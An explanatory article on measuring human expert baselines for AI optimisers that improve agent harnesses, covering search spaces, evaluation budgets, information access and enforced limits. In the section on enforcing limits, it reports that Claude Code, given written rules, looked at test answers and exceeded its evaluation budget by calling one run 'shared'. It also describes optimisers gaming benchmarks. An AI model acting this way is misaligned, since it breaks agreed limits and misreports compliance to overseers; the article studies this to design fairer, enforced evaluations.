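# Human expert baselines for judging automated improvement of AI systems

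## What is compared when a program and an expert improve the same AI system

In research on automated AI improvement, a human expert baseline is the score that skilled developers reach when they improve an AI system under stated rules. Researchers want these scores because programs now do the same job, and can rewrite parts of a poorly performing system and test the result to produce a better one. How impressive the improvement is depends on what a competent person would have achieved from the same starting point with the same resources, which nobody has checked for most published results.

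The systems being improved are mostly agents, which are programs that call a large language model repeatedly and let it use tools such as web search or a Python interpreter. The *harness*, which some papers call a "scaffold", is the code around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and decides when to call it again and when to stop. The choice of harness can greatly affect an agent's score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) ran five models through three harnesses on GAIA, a set of multi-step questions for general-purpose assistants. For one model, scores on the harder questions differed by up to 28 percentage points between harnesses.

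People have mostly tuned harnesses by hand. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes how practitioners look at failures, adjust a few rules of thumb, and try again with a small number of designs. The person or program that does this work is the *optimiser*, and the system being improved is the *target agent*. In recent work the optimiser is usually a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. An experiment therefore often involves two language models, a strong one that does the editing and a cheaper one inside the target agent that the optimiser may not replace.

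### The problem in symbols

The clearest formal statement comes from Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, a paper from the data company Scale AI. VeRO is software that lets a coding agent edit and test a target agent under enforced limits. The optimiser's ideal goal is

$$\mathbf{A}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{A} \in \mathcal{A}_r} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}},\, \mathcal{E},\, \mathbf{A}}\big[\mathcal{E}(\mathbf{A}(x))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad n_{\mathcal{E}} \leq B$$

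In words: among all the programs the rules allow, find the one with the best average score on unseen questions, without testing more often than the cap permits. Piece by piece:

- $\mathbf{A}$ is a target agent, a program that takes a task $x$ and returns an answer together with a record of its steps.
- $\mathcal{A}_r$ is the *search space*, the set of Python programs that satisfy the restrictions $r$. These fix such things as which model the agent may call and which files the optimiser may touch.
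- $\mathcal{E}$ is the grader, which gives each output a score from 0 to 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over test questions and also over chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently on a second try.
- $n_{\mathcal{E}}$ counts evaluation calls, and $B$ is the *budget*, the most calls the optimiser may make.

In VeRO's main study, each call runs the target agent on a full training or validation set of 46 to 100 questions, so a budget of eight calls allows about 400 to 800 runs.

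Nobody can find the true optimum $\mathbf{A}^*$, so in practice the aim is *lift*, the improved agent's score minus that of the agent the optimiser started from. That starting score is often called the "baseline", but it is unrelated to an expert baseline.

The questions are split into up to three sets. The optimiser studies its failures on the training set and uses the validation set to choose among the versions it has produced. The held-out test set stays hidden until the end and supplies the final score. The separation matters because an optimiser that picks the best of several noisy scores will tend to pick a lucky one. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, a follow-up benchmark from the same company, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) found that in 115 of 162 runs the chosen agent's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. They could not tell how much of the drop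 came from selection and how much from differences between the validation and test sets.

VeRO keeps the training, validation and test sets separate on only three of its five tasks. GAIA's official test answers are private, so VeRO used the same 87 questions for validation and for the reported score. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had no validation set, and VeRO chose the version with the highest training score as the best.

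### One pass of the loop

The optimiser first examines training questions, the logs of earlier runs and the agent's code. It guesses what is going wrong and edits the code, and VeRO saves the edit as a new version. The optimiser then requests an evaluation, which uses one unit of budget. If the score has dropped, it can go back to the previous version. The loop repeats until the optimiser stops or the budget runs out, and the version with the best score is selected.

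VeRO includes a case study on improving Terminus-KIRA, an open-source harness for command-line work, running Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. It passed 27 of 89 tasks and crashed or timed out on 41. Claude Code, the optimiser, read the logs and traced 11 of the crashes to a single bug, which occurred when Haiku returned a tool request as plain text instead of the structured object the harness expected. Claude Code added a type check in five places, shortened the output that each command could return, and added a few lines about efficiency to the prompt.

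All 11 crashes disappeared, but only three of those tasks then passed; the other eight failed in other ways. The new version passed 30 of the 89 tasks, gaining ten and losing seven. This case study had no held-out set, so these were the same tasks the optimiser had been working on.

The limits also need to be enforced. Ursekar and colleagues gave Claude Code the GPQA task with written rules that allowed eight training evaluations and prohibited looking at test answers, but no technical barriers enforced these rules. Claude Code printed test questions with their correct answers. It also ran nine training evaluations, which it justified by counting one as "shared".

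### What the optimisers achieved

The main study in VeRO covers five tasks. The target agent always ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Eight optimiser configurations each had three runs per task with a budget of eight, for a total of 120 runs. Two were Claude Code, with and without VeRO's tools. Five were versions of a coding agent that the researchers wrote, with different models or permissions. The eighth was GEPA, an existing method that evolves prompts. Some configurations could rewrite any of the target agent's code, while others could change little beyond its prompts.

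The configuration with the best overall average was the researchers' own agent with its full set of tools, running Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Task | What it tests | Starting score | Mean of three runs | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Multi-step questions | 0.07 | 0.26 | +0.19 |
| TAU-Bench Retail | Customer service with tools | 0.38 | 0.55 | +0.17 |
| SimpleQA | Hard factual questions | 0.61 | 0.73 | +0.12 |
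| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.60 | 0.64 | +0.04 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.01 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.61 | +0.11 |

The gains are on tasks that require an agent to use tools. Performance on science and mathematics barely changed in any of the eight configurations.

Plain Claude Code, with the same Sonnet model, averaged 0.53. Ursekar and colleagues take the gap between 0.53 and 0.61 as evidence that their software is necessary. In *AGL-SKILL*, a later study of coding agents as optimisers, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) point out that giving VeRO's tools to Claude Code changed its average by only 0.02. The rest of the gap appeared with a different coding agent, so it is hard to attribute to the tools alone.

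Three runs per cell is also a small sample. On the retail task, one configuration averaged 0.51, but its best run scored 0.72. The study did not repeat its evaluations of each version, so it is unclear how much of that spread came from chance variation in scoring.

### Why the scores are hard to read

A lift of 0.19 on GAIA means going from about six correct answers out of 87 to about 23, nearly four times as many. It is hard to judge from this comparison whether the lift is good, because the starting agent had no tools and GAIA largely tests tool use.

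For a separate experiment in the same paper, Ursekar and colleagues prepared a more sophisticated GAIA agent named Knight, with six tools, a 140-line prompt and practices borrowed from entries on the public GAIA leaderboard. It also ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Before any automated optimisation, Knight answered 38 of the same 87 questions correctly, or 0.44, while the best single run in the main study reached 0.30. So a better harness existed for this model than any the automated optimisers found in eight evaluations. This does not show that a developer could have built one in eight evaluations, because Knight's makers were not working under that cap, and the paper does not report how many hours or test runs they used.

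Lift also depends heavily on how weak the starting agent is. *HarnessOpt-Bench* ran the same optimisers on GAIA from three starting points and measured the share of the remaining room for improvement that each run captured. The average was 31% from a stub that answered nothing, 16% from an agent that scored 0.48, and 2% from one that scored 0.60.

An expert baseline can also help explain why a program fails to improve a system. When Ursekar and colleagues reran their best configuration with budgets from 2 to 32, scores stayed between 0.60 and 0.63 on GPQA (science) and between 0.89 and 0.90 on MATH. They conclude that the target model limits the scores. This is plausible for MATH, where the agent started at 0.87. For GPQA the conclusion seems premature, because the experiment shows only that this optimiser cannot use extra evaluations to raise the score. If an expert also got stuck at 0.63,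 that would support the conclusion, whereas an expert score of 0.75 would refute it.

### The missing measurement

Ursekar and colleagues say they have no data on how people perform at the optimisation task for most of their target agents. Public leaderboards show what human-built agents score on GAIA, but the builders had no fixed budget and no restricted search space. The paper proposes having expert developers improve the target agents under VeRO's *protocol*, the full set of rules for an attempt, which covers the starting system, search space, budget, information and scoring. They write that the result "would provide an upper bound for interpreting optimizer performance". Calling it an upper bound assumes that the experts would do better than the automated optimisers.

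For GAIA, this would mean giving each developer the agent that scores 0.07, the 50 training questions, GPT-4.1 mini and eight evaluations. The best program's published score is 0.26, which could be close to the developers' average or far below it. If they averaged 0.28, the program would be working at about the level of a professional. If they averaged 0.60, it would have achieved little more than a third of their improvement.

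Researchers compare their optimisers with harnesses people have already built. Lee and colleagues use hand-designed harnesses, and *HarnessOpt-Bench* lists five ready-made ones for context. The outcome varies by task. On OfficeQA, which asks questions about financial documents, the best optimiser's average gain works out to a score of about 0.78, against 0.73 for the best ready-made harness. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, it works out to about 0.45, against 0.61. These comparisons show whether a program's harness is better than an existing one. They are weak evidence of whether programs or people are better at improving agents, because the makers of the existing harnesses did not start from the benchmark's deliberately crude agents or work within its evaluation limits.

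A score labelled "human" can be an uninformative baseline, because human changes can make a system worse. Tsui and colleagues reprint scores for human-written "skills", which are folders of instructions that an agent loads for a given kind of task. These skills raised the score from 0.22 to 0.46 on OfficeQA but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.57 on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. An optimiser could therefore beat the human score on ALFWorld and still do worse than the agent does with no skill.

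*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, reports the experiment closest to the missing measurement. Twelve professional engineers who build agents had 90 minutes each to improve a harness for spreadsheet tasks. They could not change the target model, and the harness was scored on 100 tasks they had not seen. The unmodified harness passed 27.0%. Six engineers who worked from an AI-written report on the agent's failures averaged 43.2%, and six who had a report from a different system averaged 57.4%. Sixteen engineers then had two hours each on APEX-Agents, a set of long tasks in law, banking and consulting. The two groups averaged 18.4% and 20.5%, close to the starting score of 19.4%.

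Skilled people can produce a large improvement in an hour and a half on one task and none in two hours on another, so any single figure for human ability could be misleading. But the experiment was designed to compare the reports. Every engineer had a report and an AI coding assistant, so there was no comparison group without them.

Manglik and colleagues also let Claude Code improve a spreadsheet harness alone, with no report. It reached 80% in one trial and 76% in another. These scores are not directly comparable with the engineers' 57.4%, because the two target agents ran on different language models and the program's started from at least 41%, while the engineers' started from 27%. The engineers also had only 90 minutes. The program had no such time limit and could do up to five rounds of editing in the first trial and eight in the second, with a fresh evaluation after each round.

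## Deciding what the optimiser may change

In Manglik and colleagues' spreadsheet experiment, the engineers and the program improved agents that ran on different language models, which is one reason their scores are not directly comparable. A protocol avoids this problem by fixing the search space before anyone starts work, listing what the optimiser may and may not edit.

*HERA* (2026), a study of agents that need to know when to abstain, clearly lists what the optimiser may and may not change. The optimiser may add, remove or rewrite prompts, memory, the harness's own tools, skills, control logic and the settings of sub-agents (helper agents that the main agent can call). It may not change the test environment's tools, the task descriptions, the scoring rules, the data split or the execution budgets.

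### What each restriction prevents

The language model needs to be held constant first, because switching to a stronger one is the easiest way to raise a score. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a simple harness, with one tool for shell commands, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. It passed 36.5% with a small Gemini model and 69.7% with GPT-5.4. Ten rounds of automated editing of the harness then raised the GPT-5.4 score to 77.0%. The editing therefore added about 7 points, while switching from the small model to GPT-5.4, which only requires changing a setting, added about 33.

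Even with a fixed model, an optimiser can raise the score by making the agent think longer or answer each question several times. Lin and colleagues lock the reasoning setting for this reason. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatically evolved harnesses with simple "test-time scaling", which means using more computation on each task. With comparable budgets, the evolved harnesses did no better on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They did beat a search baseline on two sets of games, by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% on EdgeBench. If a protocol doesn't limit the computation used per question, evaluators may therefore mistake the effect of extra computation for better design.

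Interface rules stop the optimiser from changing the test. In a customer service benchmark, for example, the tool that issues refunds is part of the test. An optimiser that could rewrite this tool might make every refund succeed, including those the shop's policy forbids. The harness must also accept tasks and return answers in the required format, or the grader cannot score it.

Rules about libraries affect both reproducibility and what an agent can do. Ursekar and colleagues package each target agent with a file that pins the exact version of every library, so that anyone can rerun an old version of the agent under the same conditions. Libraries also affect which files an agent can read. Knight, the sophisticated GAIA agent in *VeRO*, could read PDF, Excel and Word files, while a minimal agent named Pawn could read only plain text. Pawn answered 17 of the 87 questions and Knight answered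 38. The two agents differed in many other ways, so the libraries may explain little of that gap, but a ban on new packages would make some obvious repairs to Pawn much harder.

Lin and colleagues let their optimiser write only inside the harness folder. The grader, the logs and the model's configuration are read-only, so the optimiser cannot raise its score by disabling the grader.

Data is harder to protect, because copies of many benchmarks are on the public web. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that an optimiser could find the answers there and write them into the agent, but VeRO does not guard against this. Tsui and colleagues block web access altogether, but this also removes legitimate help. In *ADIAS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) let their optimiser make one search for public information about a task before it began. Without that search, its average over three benchmarks fell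 from 88.8 to 72.9. An expert who has already read about a benchmark brings that knowledge to the experiment even if web access is blocked.

Researchers can easily overlook a restriction until an optimiser exploits its absence. Tsui and colleagues let the optimiser change nearly everything, including whether to use the language model at all. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the optimiser replaced the model in almost every run with a program that chose each action by fixed rules, and the score rose from 0.58 to nearly 1.00. On LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test, the optimised system in most runs answered some questions from the structure of the answer options and called the model only for the rest.

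Removing the model is a good solution for someone who only wants the household tasks done, and it costs almost nothing to run, but it is useless for measuring how well optimisers improve agents built on language models. The protocol has to specify which of these purposes it serves. Otherwise a developer who assumes that the model must stay will lose badly to a program that removes it.

### What VeRO's narrow and wide search spaces show

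Ursekar and colleagues varied the search space in their main study. The default version of their coding agent could rewrite any of the target agent's code. A restricted version could edit only the prompts, tool descriptions and parameters that the researchers had marked in advance. GEPA, the prompt-evolving method, worked on the same parts. All the optimisers in this table used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each score is a mean of three runs.

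| Optimiser | What it could change | GAIA | Retail | SimpleQA | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| VeRO's agent, default | Whole harness | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| VeRO's agent, restricted | Marked parts | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| GEPA | Marked parts | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Claude Code with VeRO's tools | Whole harness | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
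| Claude Code alone | Whole harness | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Ursekar and colleagues note that two quite different methods reached the same average, 0.54, when they worked on the same parts. They consider this consistent with the default agent's extra 0.07 coming from its broader changes to the harness.

The default and restricted agents make the cleanest comparison because they share a language model, a budget and most of their design. But the restriction narrowed what the agent could change and also altered how it worked, because it replaced the agent's general tool for writing files with a special one for editing the marked parts.

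Although their averages match, GEPA and the restricted agent also differed greatly on GAIA, where GEPA scored 0.21 and the restricted agent 0.11. GEPA achieved a lift of 0.14 without writing any new tools, compared with 0.19 for the agent that could change everything. So most of the 0.19 lift was available within the narrow space, but the restricted agent failed to find it. The retail task fits the researchers' explanation better, since neither narrow optimiser scored above 0.42 there, while the default agent averaged 0.55.

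But freedom to edit everything was clearly not enough to reach 0.61, though it may have been necessary. Claude Code could also change the whole harness, and it scored 0.43 on retail without VeRO's tools and 0.39 with them, close to the restricted agent's 0.42. Another version of VeRO's agent, running GPT-5.2-Codex with all the code open to it, averaged 0.52 over the five tasks, below both narrow optimisers.

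One likely reason is that optimisers with a wide space don't use much of it. After their first round of edits, VeRO's agents tried prompt changes more than half the time. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the space that researchers declare from the part that a search process can reach. For prompt search, it recommends reporting which kinds of edit the method can make, along with the objective, the budget and evidence that the search covered the space. The same advice suits an expert baseline. If people add tools while programs reword prompts, for example, a log of both sides' edits may explain the gap between their scores.

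Other studies also find that an optimiser should be allowed to change more than prompts. Lin and colleagues put components from their finished harness into the starting harness separately. The score rose from 69.7% to 75.3% with the new memory, 73.0% with the new tools and 71.9% with the new middleware, which is code that runs between the model and its tools. With only the new system prompt, it fell to 67.4%. That drop is only about two tasks out of 89. The prompt had also been developed alongside the other components, so an optimiser restricted to prompts from the start might have written a better one. All these gains are somewhat larger than they would be on new tasks, because the same tasks guided the editing.

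Letting an optimiser change more does not always produce better results. Jiang and colleagues gave five automated methods ten rounds each and the same number of test runs. The method that could edit only a document of instructions averaged 20.4 over five benchmarks, and one that edited a predefined set of components averaged 53.9. Of the three methods that could rewrite the entire harness, Meta-Harness averaged 40.0 and the other two averaged 62.6 and 78.4. The five methods differ in much more than what they may edit, so the spread among these three is the more useful finding. It suggests that how an optimiser searches can matter as much as what it may edit.

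### How the space can decide who wins

The best evidence that a search space can favour one kind of optimiser comes from tuning a small language model. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) used autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent edits a training script, runs it for five minutes and keeps the edits that improve its score. The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how badly the trained model predicts unseen text (lower is better).

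The researchers compared nine methods, each with 24 hours of GPU training time and three runs with different random seeds. Eight could change only 14 hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of layers). The ninth, a language model, could rewrite the training script freely.

Four of the eight were classical algorithms that use no language model. One of these, TPE, uses past trials to estimate which regions of the space tend to give good results, and picks its next trial from them. Another, CMA-ES, keeps a cloud of promising settings and gradually moves and reshapes it. The researchers built Centaur, a hybrid that runs CMA-ES but lets a language model override its proposal in about 30% of trials. The main comparison used Qwen3.5-27B as the language model, and the researchers also tried stronger ones.

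| Optimiser | What it could change | Mean final score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting script) | Nothing | about 0.991 |
| Qwen agent | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 |
| Qwen agent | Any training code | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9785 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | Any training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 |
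| Centaur with Qwen | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9763 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9739 |

The Qwen agent did worse than random search inside the fixed space. It stayed close to the starting settings, and its average step from one trial to the next was about a seventh of TPE's. Two other methods based on language models varied the settings widely, and 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory, compared with 11% for TPE and 56% for random search. They had access to records of which earlier trials had crashed, but apparently made little use of them.

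When the same Qwen model could edit the code, its improvement over the starting script grew from less than 0.001 to about 0.010. A much smaller Qwen model, with 0.8 billion parameters, gained nothing from being able to edit the code. So allowing code edits helped only a model that was good enough at programming to make use of them.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that free code editing narrows the gap to classical search without closing it. That conclusion is too strong for Claude Opus 4.6. Its mean is 0.0002 behind TPE's, while the standard deviations across three seeds are 0.0027 and 0.0019, so the experiment does not show which is better. The experiment also covered only one training task, gave the language models no tools, and did not count the time they spent producing answers towards the 24 hours.

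A reader who saw only the results for the fixed space would conclude that language models are very bad at this job, while one who saw only TPE and the Opus agent would judge the two about equal. Both comparisons used the same training task and GPU budget.

*SparseCraft* (2026) reports the reverse result in a fixed search space. Its agents chose settings for a chip design and the code that runs on it, and each optimiser had 15 full evaluations. On one workload, two agent runs improved on the stock design by factors of 159 and 164. The factors were 65 for random search, 18 for a relative of TPE and 1.5 for a greedy search. The agents also outperformed a set of expert configurations early in the search, but the experts had fixed these before any measurement, so they could not learn from results.

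The number of trials probably explains much of the disagreement. TPE ran about 317 trials per seed in Ferreira and colleagues' study, which is enough to learn which settings work. A classical algorithm learns very little from fifteen trials, so an optimiser with prior knowledge of chips has a large advantage. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), a study of language models that optimise code for particular hardware, supports this reading. It concludes that such models are good at exploiting prior knowledge and weak at open-ended search.

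Human experts probably resemble the language models in this respect. A developer choosing 14 numbers by hand 300 times would quite possibly lose to TPE. A sensible developer would install TPE instead, so the protocol has to specify whether that is allowed. If TPE is allowed, the "human" score inside this space will mostly measure the software, but banning it would deprive developers of a tool that professionals use all the time.

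### Restrictions that burden people and programs unequally

The same rule can hinder one side much more than the other. VeRO's own agent has shell commands only for finding and listing files, and it tests its changes through a dedicated evaluation tool. An agent designed around those tools is not hindered by this. A developer with the same tools would miss a debugger, a familiar editor and the ability to run one function on its own and see what it returns. A poor result might then reflect an unfamiliar working environment more than a lack of skill.

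Logs are another example. Lee and colleagues report that one evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of diagnostic information, and that in their most demanding setting the optimiser read a median of 82 files per round. Ten million tokens is roughly 7.5 million words, which would take a person about 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A developer given the same logs would therefore have equal access only in a formal sense.

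Unwritten rules are mostly a problem for people. Developers have professional habits, such as keeping code readable and not hard-coding answers to test questions. These habits may keep them from making changes that the rules allow, such as the one that made ALFWorld agents stop using a model. A program also has habits from its training, but they may not match the organisers' idea of what is reasonable. Developers can also ask an organiser what a rule means, which gives them an advantage unless the program receives the same answers.

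Some restrictions also cause different skills to be measured together. If everyone must write code without help, a person with a good idea may run out of time before getting it to work, while a program can write the same code in a minute. TasteVal, a study that gave experts and models the same budget, deals with this by separating experiment design from coding.

### Giving both sides the same information

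Ursekar and colleagues use the term *observation interface* for everything that determines what an optimiser can see. It covers which earlier versions the optimiser can see, how detailed the logs are, and whether it sees individual answers or only average scores. They require every optimiser in a comparison to have the same interface.

Lee and colleagues measured how much the information given to an optimiser affects its results. On a set of text classification tasks, they gave their optimiser either the earlier code and scores, the same material with written summaries, or full access including the logs of each run. The harnesses it produced had a median accuracy of 34.6% with code and scores, 34.9% with summaries added, and 50.0% with full access. Information also affects how well people do. The engineers in Manglik and colleagues' spreadsheet experiment did much better with one report on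 the agent's failures than with the other.

If a program can read full logs and a person gets only a page of averages, comparing them mainly tests how much the logs help. A practical solution is to give both the same information but let them read it in different ways. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar and colleagues do this for programs by fixing what each optimiser can see and spend without restricting its own harness. A developer could likewise use a familiar editor and a searchable log viewer, provided both tools draw on the same database as the program. Lin and colleagues' system suggests a suitable layout, with an overview of all the failures, then a report on each task, then the original logs for checking the reports. Both sides should have all three layers, because a good summary would give an advantage to whichever side had it.

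Presentation may still matter when the content is the same. In VeRO's Terminal-Bench case study, Claude Code, with a budget of 178 task runs per condition, improved the agent from 27 passes to 33 when it queried the logs through special tools, and made no net progress when it received them as files. Each condition was run only once, so the difference could easily be chance. A short pilot in which developers try the interface and report what gets in their way would be an easy safeguard.

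The shared store should also hold version history. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), a study of adapting harnesses to cheaper models, found that an optimiser without a record of its earlier edits tends to rediscover similar fixes and waste its budget on them. People also forget what they have tried, especially over several days. If developers get the same automatic saving and rollback that VeRO gives its optimisers, they don't have to keep notes by hand, and researchers can later see which edit produced which gain.

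The last requirement is to enforce the optimiser's limits. When Ursekar and colleagues gave an optimiser its limits only as written instructions, it broke some of them, even though it referred to the instructions while it worked. The evidence is one run on one task. An AI judge flagged ten messages, but six concerned the same budget overrun. The instructions were also confusing in places, since they gave a budget for a validation set that did not exist. Even so, the run shows that researchers cannot assume an optimiser will follow written instructions, and a single look at the test answers can invalidate a comparison.

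There is no reason to trust human developers more than an automated optimiser to follow the rules. A tired developer can open the wrong file or lose count of evaluations without meaning to cheat. Software should therefore enforce the same limits on both. The test questions should be stored where no participant can read them, the evaluation tool should reject requests once the evaluation budget is used up, and the model's settings should be locked. Enforcing the limits this way also protects the participants, because nobody has to take their word that they followed the rules.

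A permission system can stop an optimiser from opening the answer file, but it cannot detect an answer that the optimiser remembers from the web and writes into the code. Somebody has to read the final code to catch that, preferably without knowing whether a person or a program wrote it.

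## Setting equal budgets for people and programs

An evaluation tool can reject requests once the budget is used up, but somebody first has to decide what the budget measures. This is fairly easy when two programs compete, because both use tokens and computing time. It is harder when one side is a human developer who is paid by the hour and works limited hours. Whatever unit is chosen, some resource goes uncounted, and the side with more of that resource has an advantage.

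### Evaluation calls and test samples

VeRO's cap of eight evaluation calls gives a person and a program the same number of chances to test a version. The cap does not limit what happens between calls, so the person can think for a week and the program can generate millions of tokens. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that their budget ignores tokens, tool calls and API fees, and that two optimisers with the same number of calls may differ substantially in total computation.

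A low cap on calls probably favours people, because programs can easily try many versions quickly and a cap of eight calls removes most of that advantage. No experiment has tested this directly, and it is unclear how much programs gain from extra calls. When Ursekar and colleagues varied the cap, their agent's score on the retail task rose from 0.41 with two calls to 0.53 with 32. On GAIA it rose from 0.12 with two calls to 0.20 with eight, then fell to 0.17 with 32. But the same configuration had scored 0.26 on GAIA with eight calls in the main study. Two sets of three runs under the same cap therefore differed by 0.06, almost as much as the 0.08 difference between two calls and eight. The second experiment scored the chosen versions again, which may explain part of that gap.

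Calls also vary in size, and a full pass can be expensive. On Terminal-Bench 2, one evaluation of all 89 tasks cost about $180, so Ursekar and colleagues set the budget in individual task runs, at either 89 or 178. This lets an optimiser test a change on only some of the tasks. In one run, the optimiser tried a tighter limit on command output on 16 tasks, found that some of them needed more, and loosened it. But small tests can mislead. Another run passed 9 of 20 tasks on a subset, but its final version passed 27 of the full 89, the same number as its starting version.

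*HarnessOpt-Bench* caps both calls and samples. Ursekar and colleagues allowed 200 calls in total and enough samples to go through the development and validation sets four times each. The median optimiser made eight calls, or 4% of its allowance, but used 83% of its samples, so the sample cap limited optimisers far more than the call cap did. A human developer with two days to work might instead run out of time with most of the samples unused. People and programs would then face different limits under the same rules. A pilot with a few people would show which limit they reach first.

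Samples can also start to use more tokens during an attempt. In one *HarnessOpt-Bench* run on OfficeQA, later versions of the target agent tried each question three times, then four, five and six. Each question still counted as one sample, which is a good reason for the benchmark's additional cap on the target model's tokens.

*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) sets a price limit per question. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, a correct answer that costs more than $0.25 earns 0.9 points instead of 1. The paper compares several automated optimisers on four tasks, with 1,500 evaluations each. An evaluation is one agent attempting one problem, so the budget is roughly two to four times the size of VeRO's budget of eight calls. On ARC-AGI, it can cost up to $375 in API fees. Another task, a cloud scheduling problem, involves no language model calls, so the same number of evaluations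 costs almost nothing.

When the number of samples is fixed, checking one version uses runs that could have helped find a better one. GEPA, the prompt-evolving method, tries each candidate on three training examples and gives the promising ones a full validation run. It could fully check about seven candidates with 200 validation examples and about 13 with 100. Borthwick and colleagues tested both sizes with GEPA and with a version of autoresearch, and the smaller set gave a better test score in all eight comparisons. On the three tasks scored in percent, the gain was 1.0 to 9.1 points.

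The researchers conclude that under tight budgets the best size for a validation set tends towards zero, but their comparison of 200 with 100 doesn't establish this. Their own optimiser, RoboPhD, has no validation set and ranks agents by having three compete on 20 random training examples per round. It beat the other two methods on three of the four tasks, but it also differs from them in ways besides lacking a validation set. Twenty examples are also very few for choosing between similar agents. By the researchers' calculation, an agent with a true accuracy of 70% would come first against rivals at 69% and 68% in only 45% of rounds.

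A protocol should therefore let each side decide how to divide its samples between exploring and checking. If validation were compulsory after every edit, a program that tests fifty versions would use many more samples on it than a developer who tests five. *HarnessOpt-Bench* keeps exploring and checking from competing for samples by setting separate budgets for development and validation, although an optimiser then can't move unused validation samples to development.

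### GPU hours, elapsed time and working hours

GPU time is a sensible unit when each experiment is a training run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave experts and models 40 hours of busy time on one GPU and at most 120 hours of elapsed time, and did not count the models' own tokens. Both sides can then run the same amount of experimental work, and thinking while the GPU is idle does not count toward the 40 hours. GPU time is less useful for harness editing, where the target model usually runs on a provider's servers.

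The protocol also has to fix how many GPUs can run at once. The same 40 GPU-hours allow many rounds of learning from results if they are run on one GPU, but may allow only one round if they are run on 40 GPUs for an hour. Programs are likely to gain from parallel hardware, because they can follow dozens of experiments without losing track. The research organisation METR (2026) studied agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and gave each agent 32 GPUs. It had the impression that parallel experiments let the agents use up their token budget about twice as fast. One human contributor it interviewed had worked mostly on one GPU to save money.

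Limiting elapsed time gives both sides the same deadline, which matters to a company that needs a working agent by a certain date. But it favours programs, because they can run day and night. In a limit of 120 hours, or five days, a developer working eight hours a day gets only 40 hours of work. The developer's disadvantage is smaller when experiments are long, because a person can start one in the evening and read the results in the morning. A limit on elapsed time also doesn't restrict how many copies of a program work at once.

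Counting only active working hours avoids penalizing people for sleeping. It is a natural way to limit people's time, and the engineers in the spreadsheet experiment, for example, had 90 minutes. But programs have no good equivalent, because their working time depends on how fast the provider's servers generate text, and ten copies can do ten hours of work in one hour.

Working hours are also hard to measure, since people keep thinking about a problem when they are away from the computer. One speedrun contributor told METR that they spent roughly 500 hours over a year thinking and chatting about ideas, and that this time wasn't tied to any one of 18 records. A limit on hours at the keyboard would not have counted any of that time.

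### Tokens and money

Tokens measure how much text a model reads and writes. They are a reasonable unit for comparing two programs that use the same model, but they are less informative across different models, because prices and the quality of the work differ. A developer without an AI assistant uses no tokens, so a cap on the optimiser's tokens limits only the program, but a cap on the target agent's tokens applies equally to the developer and the program.

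It is unclear how much it matters whether the optimiser's tokens are capped. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar and colleagues found no detectable link between the number of tokens an optimiser output and its gain. But they compared runs of the same configuration and did not assign token amounts at random. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.0 did better at settings where it generated more tokens.

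Money is the only unit in which salaries, tokens and experiments can be added together. METR therefore prefers it to time, since an AI company has to choose between spending on people and on agents.

*AGL-SKILL* has the clearest dollar rule. Tsui and colleagues gave each optimiser $5, $10 or $25 to cover both its own model calls and the target agent's calls during testing, so spending more on its own calls left less for testing. About two thirds of the money went on the optimiser's own calls, but the split varied by task. With a $10 budget, the average spreadsheet run spent $5.80 on the optimiser and $3.96 on the target agent. On ALFWorld, the figures were $9.11 and $0.64, probably because testing cost almost nothing once an optimiser had removed the language model.

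The budget limits were approximate, and spreadsheet runs with a nominal $5 spent $6.46 on average, so a fair comparison should use actual spending. Larger budgets helped little. The $25 runs beat the $5 runs in two thirds of the combinations of task and coding tool, and by only 0.03 on average. A quarter of the optimisers given $25 stopped with more than a fifth of it unspent.

These amounts are far too small for a person. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for expert salaries, $25 pays for less than 13 minutes of work and leaves nothing for running tests. Two days of a developer's work costs about $2,000, and a program that stops early may not be able to use that much. Equal dollar budgets therefore strongly favour programs when the budget is small, but this advantage may shrink or reverse as the budget grows.

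Results measured in dollars also go out of date. Wages vary between countries, and token costs depend on engineering as well as list prices. In preliminary tests, Jaffe and Sherburn cut their models' API costs about fivefold by making better use of cached prompts, with no change in measured performance.

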